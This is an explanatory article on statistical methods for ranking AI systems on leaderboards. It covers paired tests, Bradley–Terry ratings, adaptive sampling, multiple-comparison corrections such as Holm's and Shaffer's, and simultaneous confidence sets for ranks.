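# Significance testing and adaptive sampling when ranking many systems on a leaderboard

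## What a leaderboard estimates and how its data arrive

A leaderboard is a table that ranks competing systems by how well they did on a common test. In artificial intelligence, the systems are mostly language models, agents built on them, and translation engines. Developers advertise first-place rankings, and customers use the order to decide what to buy. But every score is based on a limited number of test questions or human votes, and a different set would have given somewhat different scores and possibly a different order.

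Significance testing is the standard statistical method for deciding whether a difference is larger than chance would readily produce. Its textbook form assumes a single planned comparison and an amount of data fixed in advance. Leaderboards routinely break both assumptions. They rank dozens or hundreds of systems at once, and many operators use adaptive sampling, which means they look at the results so far before choosing what to evaluate next.

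### True scores and true ranks

Suppose a system answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly. Its score of 80% is exact for those 500 questions, but most readers want to know how often the system would be right on questions of this kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made that question precise by treating the 500 questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen pool. The system's true score is its average over the whole pool, and the 80% is an estimate of it.

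*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the random error in the estimate into data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be drawn. Prediction noise arises because a language model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise, but reducing data noise requires more questions.

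*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) defines the true score more narrowly, as the average over the benchmark's own fixed list of items. Running every system on every item then gives the true scores, so an evaluator needs statistics only when a full run costs too much. Under this definition, a lead of one item in 500 is a real but trivial difference. Wang accepts the narrower definition where the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. For most benchmarks, the wider definition seems closer to what people take a leaderboard to mean.

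*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a system's true rank as one plus the number of systems whose true score is strictly higher. Four systems with true scores of 82, 80, 80 and 75 therefore have true ranks 1, 2, 2 and 4. A system's rank depends on which other systems are in the table. It is also sensitive to estimation error, because where scores are close together, an error of a fraction of a point can move a system several places.

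### Shared items and pairwise battles

Leaderboard data come in two main forms. In the first, every system answers the same items and gets a score on each. The scores form a grid with a row for each system and a column for each item, and the average of a system's row is meaningful without reference to the other systems.

The second form has no answer key. On the website that Chiang and colleagues describe, a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous systems reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply before learning the systems' names. Each such vote is a pairwise battle. Because visitors choose the prompts, the systems don't all answer the same set. A vote shows only that one reply beat another, so both could be good or both could be bad. The site, now called Arena, listed 427 systems and 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

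### One comparison on 500 items

The basic test of whether one system is better than another is easiest to follow when both attempt the same items. Suppose system A solves 80% of 500 items and system B solves 78%. Both systems solve 380 of the items, A alone solves 20, B alone solves 10, and neither solves the other 90.

A significance test instead assumes the null hypothesis, which here is that A and B have the same true score. It then compares the observed gap with its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. If a system answers a share p of n items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 1.8 percentage points for A and 1.9 for B. If the two systems had answered separate sets of questions, their errors would be independent and the standard error of the gap would be √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points. The z-score, which is the gap divided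 by its standard error, would then be 2/2.6 ≈ 0.8.

The p-value, computed from z, is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. For z = 0.8 it is about 44%, so the gap is unremarkable. A tester fixes an error level in advance, usually 5%, and declares a difference only when the p-value falls below it. At the 5% level, this happens when z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. When two systems are truly equal, the tester will still declare a difference about one time in twenty. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the systems are equal.

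A confidence interval gives the same information in the units of the scores. The 95% interval is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and intervals computed this way contain the true gap in 95% of repetitions.

The calculation so far has ignored the fact that A and B answered the same questions. Wang compares this to an exam. If one student gets 50% this year and another got 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier, but that can't explain the gap if both students took the same exam. The paired analysis uses the shared questions by first taking the difference on each item, which is +1 on 20 items, −1 on 10, and 0 on the other 470. The average difference is still 2 points, but its standard error is only 1.1.

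| | Treated as independent | Paired by item |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |
| z | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| p-value | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −3.0 to +7.0 points | −0.1 to +4.1 points |

The variance (squared standard error) of the difference between two systems' scores, A and B, is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B). The covariance term measures how much the two systems tend to score low on the same items. Treating the scores as independent sets that term to zero and so ignores this agreement.

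McNemar's test is a simple equivalent of the paired test for right-or-wrong scores, and it uses only the items on which the systems disagree. The items on which both agree "carry no information about a difference between them" (*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, 2026). Under the null hypothesis each of the 30 disagreements is a coin toss, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a general one, computes the p-value directly from the coin-toss distribution. The probability that either system wins at least 20 of the 30 is about 10%. This is slightly more than the 7% in the table because the z-score relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is less accurate with so few informative items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against that approximation on benchmarks with fewer than a few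 hundred items.

None of these versions is significant at the 5% level, but A and B may still differ, because the paired interval includes a lead of four points.

The example also makes pairing look more effective than it usually is. Its two systems' item scores have a correlation of about 0.82, while Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a companion to Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired z would be only 1.1. Wang's rule of thumb similarly puts the paired standard error of a gap, across many benchmarks, close to the standard error of one system's score. By that rule, a typical pair of systems with around 80% accuracy on 500 items would have to differ by about 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

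### Scores from battles: the Bradley–Terry model

Battles need an extra step, because votes about pairs have to become one number per system. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each system m a score ξ, and says that m beats m′ with probability

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

Two systems with equal scores are equally likely to win a battle. A system with a lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of battles, a lead of 1 about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Chiang and colleagues therefore fix one system's score at zero so that the other scores have unique values. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

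Leaderboards usually multiply this scale by a constant when they publish ratings. In the Elo system used in chess, a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one. If Arena's ratings follow the same convention, the leader in November 2026 would win 51% of battles against the runner-up, which was 7 points behind, and 54% against the tenth-placed system, which was 26 points behind.

The model makes the strong simplifying assumption that odds multiply: if A beats B at two to one and B beats C at two to one, A must beat C at four to one. Real voters may not follow this pattern. They may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The fitted scores are then a best compromise, which depends on how much weight each pair gets. Chiang and colleagues therefore define a system's true score for a mix in which every pair counts equally. With a different mix, the same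 voters with the same opinions could yield different true scores. When systems are scored on shared items, the order in which the evaluator runs them does not affect the true score.

### Why evaluators choose as they go

Telling close systems apart takes many battles. A 51% win rate is significantly different from 50% at the 5% level only after roughly 9,600 direct battles between the two systems. The Bradley–Terry model needs fewer direct battles because it also uses the systems' battles against third parties, but in January 2024 the Chatbot Arena data contained only about 8,000 votes per system across all opponents.

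Data on agents, which work through a task in many steps, are limited by money rather than by how many votes people will cast. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at June 2026 prices, one pass of a frontier model over the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, and a harder set of 517 tasks cost up to $2,270. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Most of these amounts cover only one attempt per task, so the results still contain prediction noise.

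If every system is judged on the same number of items, much of this money goes to systems that clearly have no chance of ranking first. The alternative is to spend it where doubt remains, which is the subject of the mathematical theory of multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must decide before each pull which lever to try. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to human evaluation of translations. Each system is an arm, and pulling the arm means paying a person to judge that system on one more item. On a battle leaderboard, each pull picks a pair of systems.

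A bandit procedure has a sampling rule for choosing the next arm from the results so far and a stopping rule, which may simply be a budget. If the aim is to name a winner, it also has a recommendation rule, which need not pick the system with the highest score. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, first subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, so that a system does not win just because it did very well on a few items. In their experiments, the procedure often picked a system at or very near the top for 1–2% of the cost of a full evaluation.

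The gambler and the evaluator have different goals. The gambler keeps the winnings from every pull, so once A looks better than B, there is little reason to keep playing B. A company that routes live customers among several systems is in the same position. The evaluator cares only whether the final answer is right, an aim known as best-arm identification, so if B is close behind A, the next evaluation should go to B. A rule designed for the gambler can collect a lot of data on the leader but too little on its closest rival to tell whether the lead is real.

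### Two separate problems

The test on 500 items made a single comparison, with a sample size that did not depend on the answers. With more comparisons, false positives accumulate. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four systems with identical true scores on 400 shared questions and ran all six pairwise tests at the 5% level. In 19% of 2,000 repetitions, at least one test found a significant difference. The probability of at least one such false positive is the family-wise error rate. Without a correction, it rises as systems are added to the leaderboard, even when every system answers every item and the sampling plan is fixed in advance.

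Breaking the second condition causes errors even when comparing only two systems. The cutoff of 1.96 is valid if the sample would have been 500 items regardless of the results. An evaluator who keeps checking the results and stops when the lead looks convincing is more likely to be misled by a lead that arose by chance. Live leaderboards have sampling rules that depend on results. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out a policy of gathering votes on a new system until its rating "stabilizes", with a minimum of 1,000, so the amount of data depends on the votes. The 30 April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also allowed extra sampling of new or leading systems, which makes the mix of opponents depend on which systems are ahead.

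Making many comparisons and stopping early require separate corrections. Stricter cutoffs for many comparisons work only if each p-value is valid, and a p-value that stays valid under early stopping still accounts for only one comparison.

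## How many comparisons a ranking makes, and which errors to control

A ranking of 20 systems contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 claims of the form "A is better than B", one for each pair. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses a family when they want to control the error rate across the whole set. If all 20 systems have the same true score and an evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the tests produce 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false orderings on average.

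### Two error rates

For 20 tied systems with equally noisy scores, the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false statement in the family) is about 92%. It would be almost 100% if the 190 pairwise tests were independent, but tests that share a system tend to fail together, because a system with a lucky score seems to beat several rivals at once. For the same reason, the rate was 19% for the four tied systems that Mandujano Reyes simulated, whereas six independent tests would have given 26%.

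The false discovery rate is the expected share of false statements among those made. When all 20 systems are tied, every statement made is false, so this rate is also 92%. The two rates differ when some systems are truly better than others. Suppose the systems form two groups of ten, tied within each group, and the gap between the groups is wide enough for every cross-group test to detect. Uncorrected tests then yield 100 true statements and, on average, 4.5 false ones.

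| Uncorrected tests at 5% | All 20 tied | Two tied groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false orderings | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Family-wise error rate | 92% | 86% |
| False discovery rate | 92% | 4% |

The second table of systems already meets a 5% standard for false discoveries, although it very probably contains a false ordering. All its errors are between systems in the same group, where readers most need help, but the easy comparisons between groups lower the overall share of false discoveries.

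Real leaderboards have the same structure. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, tests 36 pairs with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the false discovery rate. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position i, that is no larger than i × 0.05/36. It then declares a difference for that pair and every pair before it. Here 34 pairs passed, including all 28 that were two or more places apart. The two that failed were neighbours, and three other neighbouring pairs passed only narrowly. A 5% false discovery rate allows roughly 1.7 false differences among 34, and any errors are most likely to be among the six neighbouring pairs that passed. The result therefore supports the broad order better than it supports any one of those six differences. The usual proof for Benjamini–Hochberg also covers only independent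 tests and some kinds of positive dependence, and comparisons that share systems need not meet either condition.

People tend to quote leaderboard comparisons one at a time, so the family-wise rate is usually the more suitable one to control.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests, m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so if each of m tests has a false-positive probability of at most 0.05/m, the family-wise error rate is at most 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

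For 190 pairs, a difference between two systems is significant only if its p-value is below 0.00026, which means a z-score above 3.65 instead of 1.96. By Wang's rule of thumb, two typical systems with around 80% accuracy on 500 items would have to differ by about 6.5 points instead of 3.5.

The number of items a benchmark needs rises slowly as the number of tests grows. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how many items are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, a benchmark needs 2.11 times as many items as for a single test. The same formula gives 2.6 times as many for 190 tests and 4.4 times as many for 90,951 tests, the number of pairs among the 427 systems on Arena's text leaderboard.

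Holm's 1979 procedure rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), then 0.05/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

In an example from Mandujano Reyes, six small open systems answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects, and scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. An ordinary paired test gave p-values below 0.05 for five of the 15 pairs. The table below lists the four smallest p-values and the cutoffs that each procedure sets. The last column is for a refinement by Shaffer, described later.

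| Gap in points | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Shaffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | under 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0050 |
| 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0050 |
| 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 |

Three pairs pass and the fourth fails, so Holm's procedure stops there. These three are certified comparisons, meaning results of a procedure that controls its error rate. None is between neighbours in the ranking, and the top system has no certified lead over the systems ranked second, third or fourth.

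Holm can relax its cutoff after looking at the results and still keep the chance of any false rejection to at most 5%. Hemerik (2026) gives a short proof in *Multiple Testing*. Suppose N of the null hypotheses are true. By the Bonferroni argument, there is at least a 95% chance that all N of their p-values are above 0.05/N. If they are, then when Holm reaches the first true null hypothesis, it has rejected only false ones, so at least N hypotheses remain and the cutoff is at most 0.05/N. The true hypothesis is therefore not rejected, and the procedure stops.

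Both methods concern the null hypothesis that two systems are equal. If the systems differ, a test can also put them in the wrong order. Bonferroni controls this error too, because the probability that a two-sided test gives the wrong direction is at most half its error level. Proving such control is harder for step-down procedures such as Holm's. *On Stepwise Control of Directional Errors under Independence and Some Dependence* (2016) approaches the problem by splitting each comparison into two one-sided hypotheses.

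### One model for all the scores

Mandujano Reyes also fitted one mixed-effects model to all six systems. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, effects of the system, the subject and the particular question, and noise. The question effect serves the same purpose as pairing. Adding it to the model reduced the standard error of a gap between systems from 1.57 points to 1.30, close to the 1.28 of a paired test.

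With Bonferroni, this model certifies only two of the three pairs. It gives every pair the same standard error, which raises the third p-value to 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes takes this as a sign of how much a borderline claim can depend on the choice between two defensible procedures. But the disagreement comes largely from using Bonferroni. Holm's third cutoff is 0.0038, so the pair would pass. It also passes Tukey's method, which sets its cutoff from the distribution of the largest gap among tied systems, with an adjusted p-value of 0.040. (An adjusted p-value is the smallest error level at which the whole procedure would still reject that hypothesis.)

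The study recommends first running a global test of whether the systems differ at all, then pairwise tests. The pairwise tests still need correction. Hemerik notes that Fisher's "least significant difference" procedure, which runs uncorrected pairwise tests after a significant global test, controls the family-wise error rate only when all systems are tied. If 19 systems are tied and one is far worse, the global test almost always detects a difference, and the 171 uncorrected tests among the tied systems then produce 8.6 false orderings on average.

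### Pairs are logically linked

Holm's cutoffs allow for any combination of true and false hypotheses. Shaffer pointed out in 1986 that some combinations are impossible when the hypotheses compare pairs of systems. *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* (García and Herrera, 2008) illustrates this with three systems. If A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both, so at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true. After rejecting the first hypothesis, Shaffer's method can therefore test both of the others at the full 5%, where Holm's would start at 2.5%.

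With six systems, once the first hypothesis is rejected, at most 10 of the 15 can be true, which is the number of pairs among five tied systems. Shaffer's cutoff in the table therefore rises straight to 0.05/10. The fourth pair's p-value is still above that cutoff.

The links made more difference in García and Herrera's own example, which compares five classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) on 30 data sets. A Bonferroni cutoff found differences in four of the ten pairs, Holm's method in five and Shaffer's in six. Bergmann and Hommel's method, which checks every combination of hypotheses that could be true together, found eight.

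Such exhaustive checking is practical only for small tables. The number of combinations is the number of ways to sort the systems into tied groups, leaving out the case with no ties. That is 51 for five systems and 21,146 for nine, but about 52 trillion for 20. Shaffer's simpler method is still easy to run on a large table, but it gains less there. With 20 systems, the first rejection reduces the count only from 190 to 171.

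### Learning the correlation from the data

Bonferroni and Holm guard against the worst possible dependence between tests. A step-down procedure that Romano and Wolf published in 2005 instead estimates the actual dependence with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by redrawing from the data. On shared-item scores it works as follows:

1. Draw as many items as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, and keep all the systems' scores on each drawn item together.
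2. For every pair, measure how far the gap in this new sample is from the gap in the real data, in standard errors. Record the largest of these distances.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The cutoff is the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.
4. Reject equality for every pair whose z-score in the real data, ignoring its sign, is above the cutoff. Remove those pairs, recompute the cutoff from the rest, and continue until a round rejects nothing.

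A false positive occurs in the first round only if the largest z-score among the truly equal pairs exceeds the cutoff. That z-score can't be larger than the maximum over all pairs, which exceeds the cutoff only 5% of the time. The later rounds are valid because, as in Holm's procedure, every truly equal pair stays in the set used to compute the cutoff until the first false positive.

Keeping each item's scores together when resampling preserves the correlation between systems, and therefore between tests. If many tests tend to go wrong at the same time, the largest error is smaller than it would be among independent tests, and so is the cutoff. For 20 equally noisy and equally correlated systems, the cutoff is about 3.54, compared with 3.65 for Bonferroni, which reduces the number of items needed by only about 5%. The benefit is larger where dependence is strong. In Hemerik's analysis of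 riboflavin production data, Holm's method rejects 53 hypotheses and the resampling method rejects 74. The benefit might be similar on a leaderboard with many near-copies, such as fine-tuned versions of one base model.

Correlation between systems' scores on shared items helps much more, because it shrinks the standard error of each gap. Across 40 comparisons of five open systems on four benchmarks, Kotawala found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. Correcting for 40 tests multiplies the number of items needed by 2.11, so pairing almost exactly offsets the correction in this case.

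The bootstrap guarantee is approximate and requires enough items. Holm's procedure with the exact coin-toss version of McNemar's test has no such limitation. *CADEngBench* (2026), which tests systems on computer-aided design, uses that combination for the 28 pairs among its eight systems.

### Which comparisons belong to the family

All these corrections take the family as given, and evaluators disagree about what it should be. A study of nine systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, shows when the choice matters. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, took the scores from the 2024 report on Meta's Llama 3 models and applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant:

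- Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points.
- Llama 3 70B led Nemotron-4 340B by 1.0 points.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points.

All three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Only the total scores were public, so the tests had to be unpaired. A paired analysis might well find significant differences between some of these systems.

Chandrahas argues that the family must contain all 36 pairs, because the ranking implies all of them even if a reader looks only at neighbours. In this case, a family of only the eight neighbouring pairs gives the same result. With either family, Holm rejects the clear differences first and three hypotheses remain. The smallest of their p-values is about 0.022, which is above the cutoff of 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so none of the three is rejected. Someone who had planned only to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o would get a different result, because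 that gap on its own has a p-value of about 0.03, which is significant at the 5% level.

For 20 systems and a Bonferroni correction, the main candidates compare as follows.

| Family | Tests | Cutoff for z | Items needed, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 190 | 3.65 | 2.6 |
| Neighbours only | 19 | 3.01 | 1.9 |
| One system against each of the others | 19 | 3.01 | 1.9 |
| One pair | 1 | 1.96 | 1.0 |

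Testing only neighbouring systems can establish a complete order, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, nobody has to test A against C. But if any two neighbours between first and tenth place are too close to call, these tests don't show whether the first system is better than the tenth.

Kotawala declares two families of comparisons in advance, neighbouring pairs and all pairs, and applies them to the top ten systems on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark of 12,032 questions. A gap counts as resolved only if the benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time, which is a stricter criterion than significance. Four of the nine neighbouring gaps fail under either family. By Kotawala's figures, a fifth gap, between the fifth- and sixth-placed systems, should also fail when the family is all 45 pairs, because the number of questions required rises from 5,786 to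 about 12,400. That gap is still significant, with a p-value of 0.000058.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, advises against testing all pairs when the only question is whether a newly proposed method is better than the existing ones. Comparing only the new method with each of the others lowers the cutoff for ten classifiers from 3.16 to 2.77. García and Herrera reply that a review of existing methods has no new method to use as the reference, and that repeating the analysis with a different reference method each time can fail to control the family-wise error.

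A further problem arises when the reference system is whichever one ranked first. With 20 equally good systems and a correction for 19 tests, the top-scoring system appears significantly better than at least one other about 23% of the time. The 19-test correction is valid when the reference system is chosen before anyone sees the scores, such as a new release.

A customer choosing between two particular systems has the best case for an uncorrected test, again provided they chose the pair before seeing the results. The publisher of a leaderboard can't know which pair each reader had in mind, and many readers will pick a pair because its gap looks striking. A family-wise guarantee over all pairs covers any pair they pick. It also supports statements about a system's place in the table (rank sets), which depend on its comparisons with every other system. Correcting for all pairs is therefore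 the safest default for a public ranking, and it is only moderately more demanding than testing neighbours.

Even that family may be too narrow if the table has several columns. *CADEngBench* applies the Holm correction separately within each metric. This limits the error rate to 5% for each metric, but the chance of at least one false statement across four metrics could be as high as 20%. A leaderboard that keeps adding systems needs different methods because its family of comparisons keeps growing.

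### When the verdict depends on the other systems

An older tradition compares classifiers by their mean ranks. Accuracies on different data sets may not be comparable, so Demšar recommends ranking the classifiers on each data set and averaging the ranks. The Friedman test first checks whether the mean ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test declares two classifiers different when their mean ranks are at least a critical difference apart:

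$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here k is the number of classifiers, N is the number of data sets, and q is a cutoff that accounts for comparing every pair of classifiers. The sample consists of data sets instead of test questions, so the conclusion applies to performance on further data sets of the same kind.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that a classifier's mean rank depends on which others are in the comparison. In their first example, classifiers A and B each win on ten of 20 data sets, always by 30 points. A test of A and B alone gives a p-value of 1. The researchers then add three classifiers that fall between A and B on the data sets where B wins, but not on those where A wins. B now ranks four places above A on the data sets it wins and only one place below A on the rest. Their mean ranks therefore differ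 by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so B is significantly better under the mean-ranks test.

Extra classifiers can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with two unequal classifiers and 20 data sets, a simple count of wins detected the difference 94% of the time. After the researchers added three much stronger classifiers, the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. Adding them did not change the gap between the two mean ranks, but it increased k in the formula.

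The effect also appears in real results. On 54 data sets, the z-score for the same two classifiers was 3.06 when one pair of other classifiers was included in the comparison and 2.46 when a different pair was, with a significance cutoff of 2.64. The difference was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs. Benavoli and colleagues add that a researcher can widen a new method's lead over a rival by entering several weaker variants of it, because the variants rank between the two whenever the new method wins. Developers who enter many versions of one system could benefit in the same way on a leaderboard that uses mean ranks.

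Their remedy is to test each pair using only its own results, with the sign test (which counts wins) or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test (which also ranks the gaps by size), and then correct for the number of pairs. For the two classifiers above, the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are included.

Mean-rank diagrams are still in use. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, criticise them on different grounds, for counting a win by 0.01% as much as a win by 50%. They propose weighting each rank by the score's distance from the worst score on that data set, as a fraction of the range from worst to best. A new entrant with the best or worst score can therefore still change the comparison between two others.

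*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) goes further and proposes a grid of pairwise results in which no outcome depends on other entrants. A family-wise correction can't fully meet that standard, because its cutoff depends on the number of comparisons in the family. But under Bonferroni's or Holm's procedure, adding systems can only make the cutoff stricter for an existing pair, so it may make a significant difference non-significant but never the reverse. Holm's procedure avoids even this effect if the new systems are clearly different from all the others, because it rejects the null hypotheses for their comparisons first and is then left with the same number of comparisons as before.

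## Turning comparisons into statements about ranks

A list of certified comparisons for 20 systems can have 190 entries, and most readers want something shorter, such as whether a system is first or at least in the top five. They can find this in the system's rank set, which is the range of ranks consistent with the data.

### Counting certified comparisons

If a procedure certifies three systems as better than B, then B can't rank higher than fourth. If it certifies two systems in a table of M as worse than B, then B can't rank lower than M − 2. In general:

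- best possible rank = 1 + the number of systems certified better
- worst possible rank = M − the number of systems certified worse

Suppose five systems answer the same items, and the standard error of the gap between any two systems' scores is 1.8 points. A Bonferroni correction for the ten pairs sets the cutoff for z at 2.81, so a gap must be larger than 5.1 points to be statistically significant. Five of the ten gaps are larger than that.

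| System | Score | Certified better than it | Certified worse than it | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| B | 81 | none | E | 1 to 4 |
| C | 80 | none | E | 1 to 4 |
| D | 77 | A | E | 2 to 4 |
| E | 70 | A, B, C, D | none | 5 |

If every certified comparison is true, every rank set contains its system's true rank, because the systems counted as better are better and those counted as worse are worse. The procedure keeps the probability that at least one certified comparison is false to at most 5%, so there is at least a 95% probability that all five sets are correct, which makes them simultaneous.

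The same argument applies to ties. If A and B have equal true scores, any certified comparison between them is false, so the 5% already includes that error.

The table also shows that A, B and C could each be first, and that all but E could be in the top two. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, prove that a list of possible top-k systems compiled from simultaneous sets leaves out a true member with probability at most 5%. A system definitely belongs in the top k only if its worst possible rank is k or better. Here A meets that condition for the top three, but no system meets it for the top two.

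Rank sets lose some information. The sets for A and D overlap at ranks 2 and 3, yet A is certified better than D. Readers who treat overlapping rank sets as ties will miss real differences, so a leaderboard that publishes rank sets should also publish the certified comparisons.

### One system or all of them

A developer who cares about only one system, chosen before seeing the results, needs only the comparisons that involve it. Having fewer comparisons allows a lower cutoff. The resulting marginal rank set contains that system's true rank with 95% probability.

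If a leaderboard shows a marginal 95% confidence set for the rank of each of 20 systems, one set could be wrong on average. A public leaderboard therefore needs simultaneous sets, which stay valid whichever row a reader looks up.

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) illustrate marginal and simultaneous sets in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* with five areas of the United States, ranked by how far children from poor families rise in the income distribution. The two kinds of set happen to be identical in this example.

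| Area | Estimate | Standard error | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

Albany has by far the most precise estimate, but its rank is still uncertain because Jordan's estimate is so noisy that Jordan might really be last. Similarly, a new system with few votes can widen the rank sets of established systems on a leaderboard, even when their own scores are precise.

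Adding more competitors also widens the rank sets. Mogstad and colleagues found narrow sets for the 50 most populous areas, but the ranking became much less informative when they included every area in the country.

### Three ways to certify the comparisons

The counting rule works with any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate, provided that rate also counts errors of direction. The main published methods differ in how they test the pairs.

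Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, use Tukey's cutoff, which is based on the largest gap among tied systems. They assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed with known standard errors. The probability that every system's set of ranks is correct is exactly 95% if all the systems are tied, and higher otherwise.

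They also offer a less strict version that assumes no two systems are exactly tied. It works because a false comparison doesn't always make a rank set wrong. If the procedure wrongly certifies A as better than B, B's best possible rank becomes 2, which doesn't rule out a true rank of 5. The cutoff can therefore be lower without losing the 95% guarantee for the rank sets, but the guarantee no longer covers the individual comparisons.

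When all systems answer the same items, the independence assumption gives up the benefit of pairing.

Mogstad and colleagues avoid this loss by estimating the correlations from the data. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a software version that, much like Romano and Wolf's bootstrap, finds the cutoff from the largest error across all pairs. It draws the systems' errors from a normal distribution with the estimated variances and covariances instead of redrawing items. For a marginal set, it uses only the pairs that include the chosen system. A step-down refinement can certify further pairs. The method needs only score estimates and their covariances, so it works for Bradley–Terry scores as well as for averages over items. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies it to language models whose scores depend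 on the prompt. The method's guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) offers an alternative whose guarantee holds at any sample size, but it assumes that no true scores are tied.

Neuhof and Benjamini run a paired test in each direction for every pair and apply Holm's correction to all M(M − 1) tests. The null hypothesis in each test is that one particular system is no better than the other, so certifying a pair in the wrong order counts as a false rejection, and Holm's standard proof covers it. With 20 systems, the strictest cutoff for z is 3.65, the same for these 380 one-sided tests as for 190 two-sided tests. Neuhof and Benjamini designed the method to rank the inputs of a prediction model by importance. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), which develops rank sets that stay valid as data accumulate, computes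 these "Holm rank sets" for a language-model leaderboard.

The choice among these cutoffs usually matters less than the choice of what to count as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, demonstrate this with 15 language models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. They computed marginal rank sets in three ways from the same average scores:

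- **Every answer as a separate observation.** With 570,000 observations per model, even the closely spaced models in the middle of the table each had only one possible rank.
- **Each subject as one observation.** The sets became wider, and three models could have been fourth from the top.
- **Each prompt wording as one observation.** The sets were narrow again, even when the researchers used only 57 wordings to match the number of subjects.

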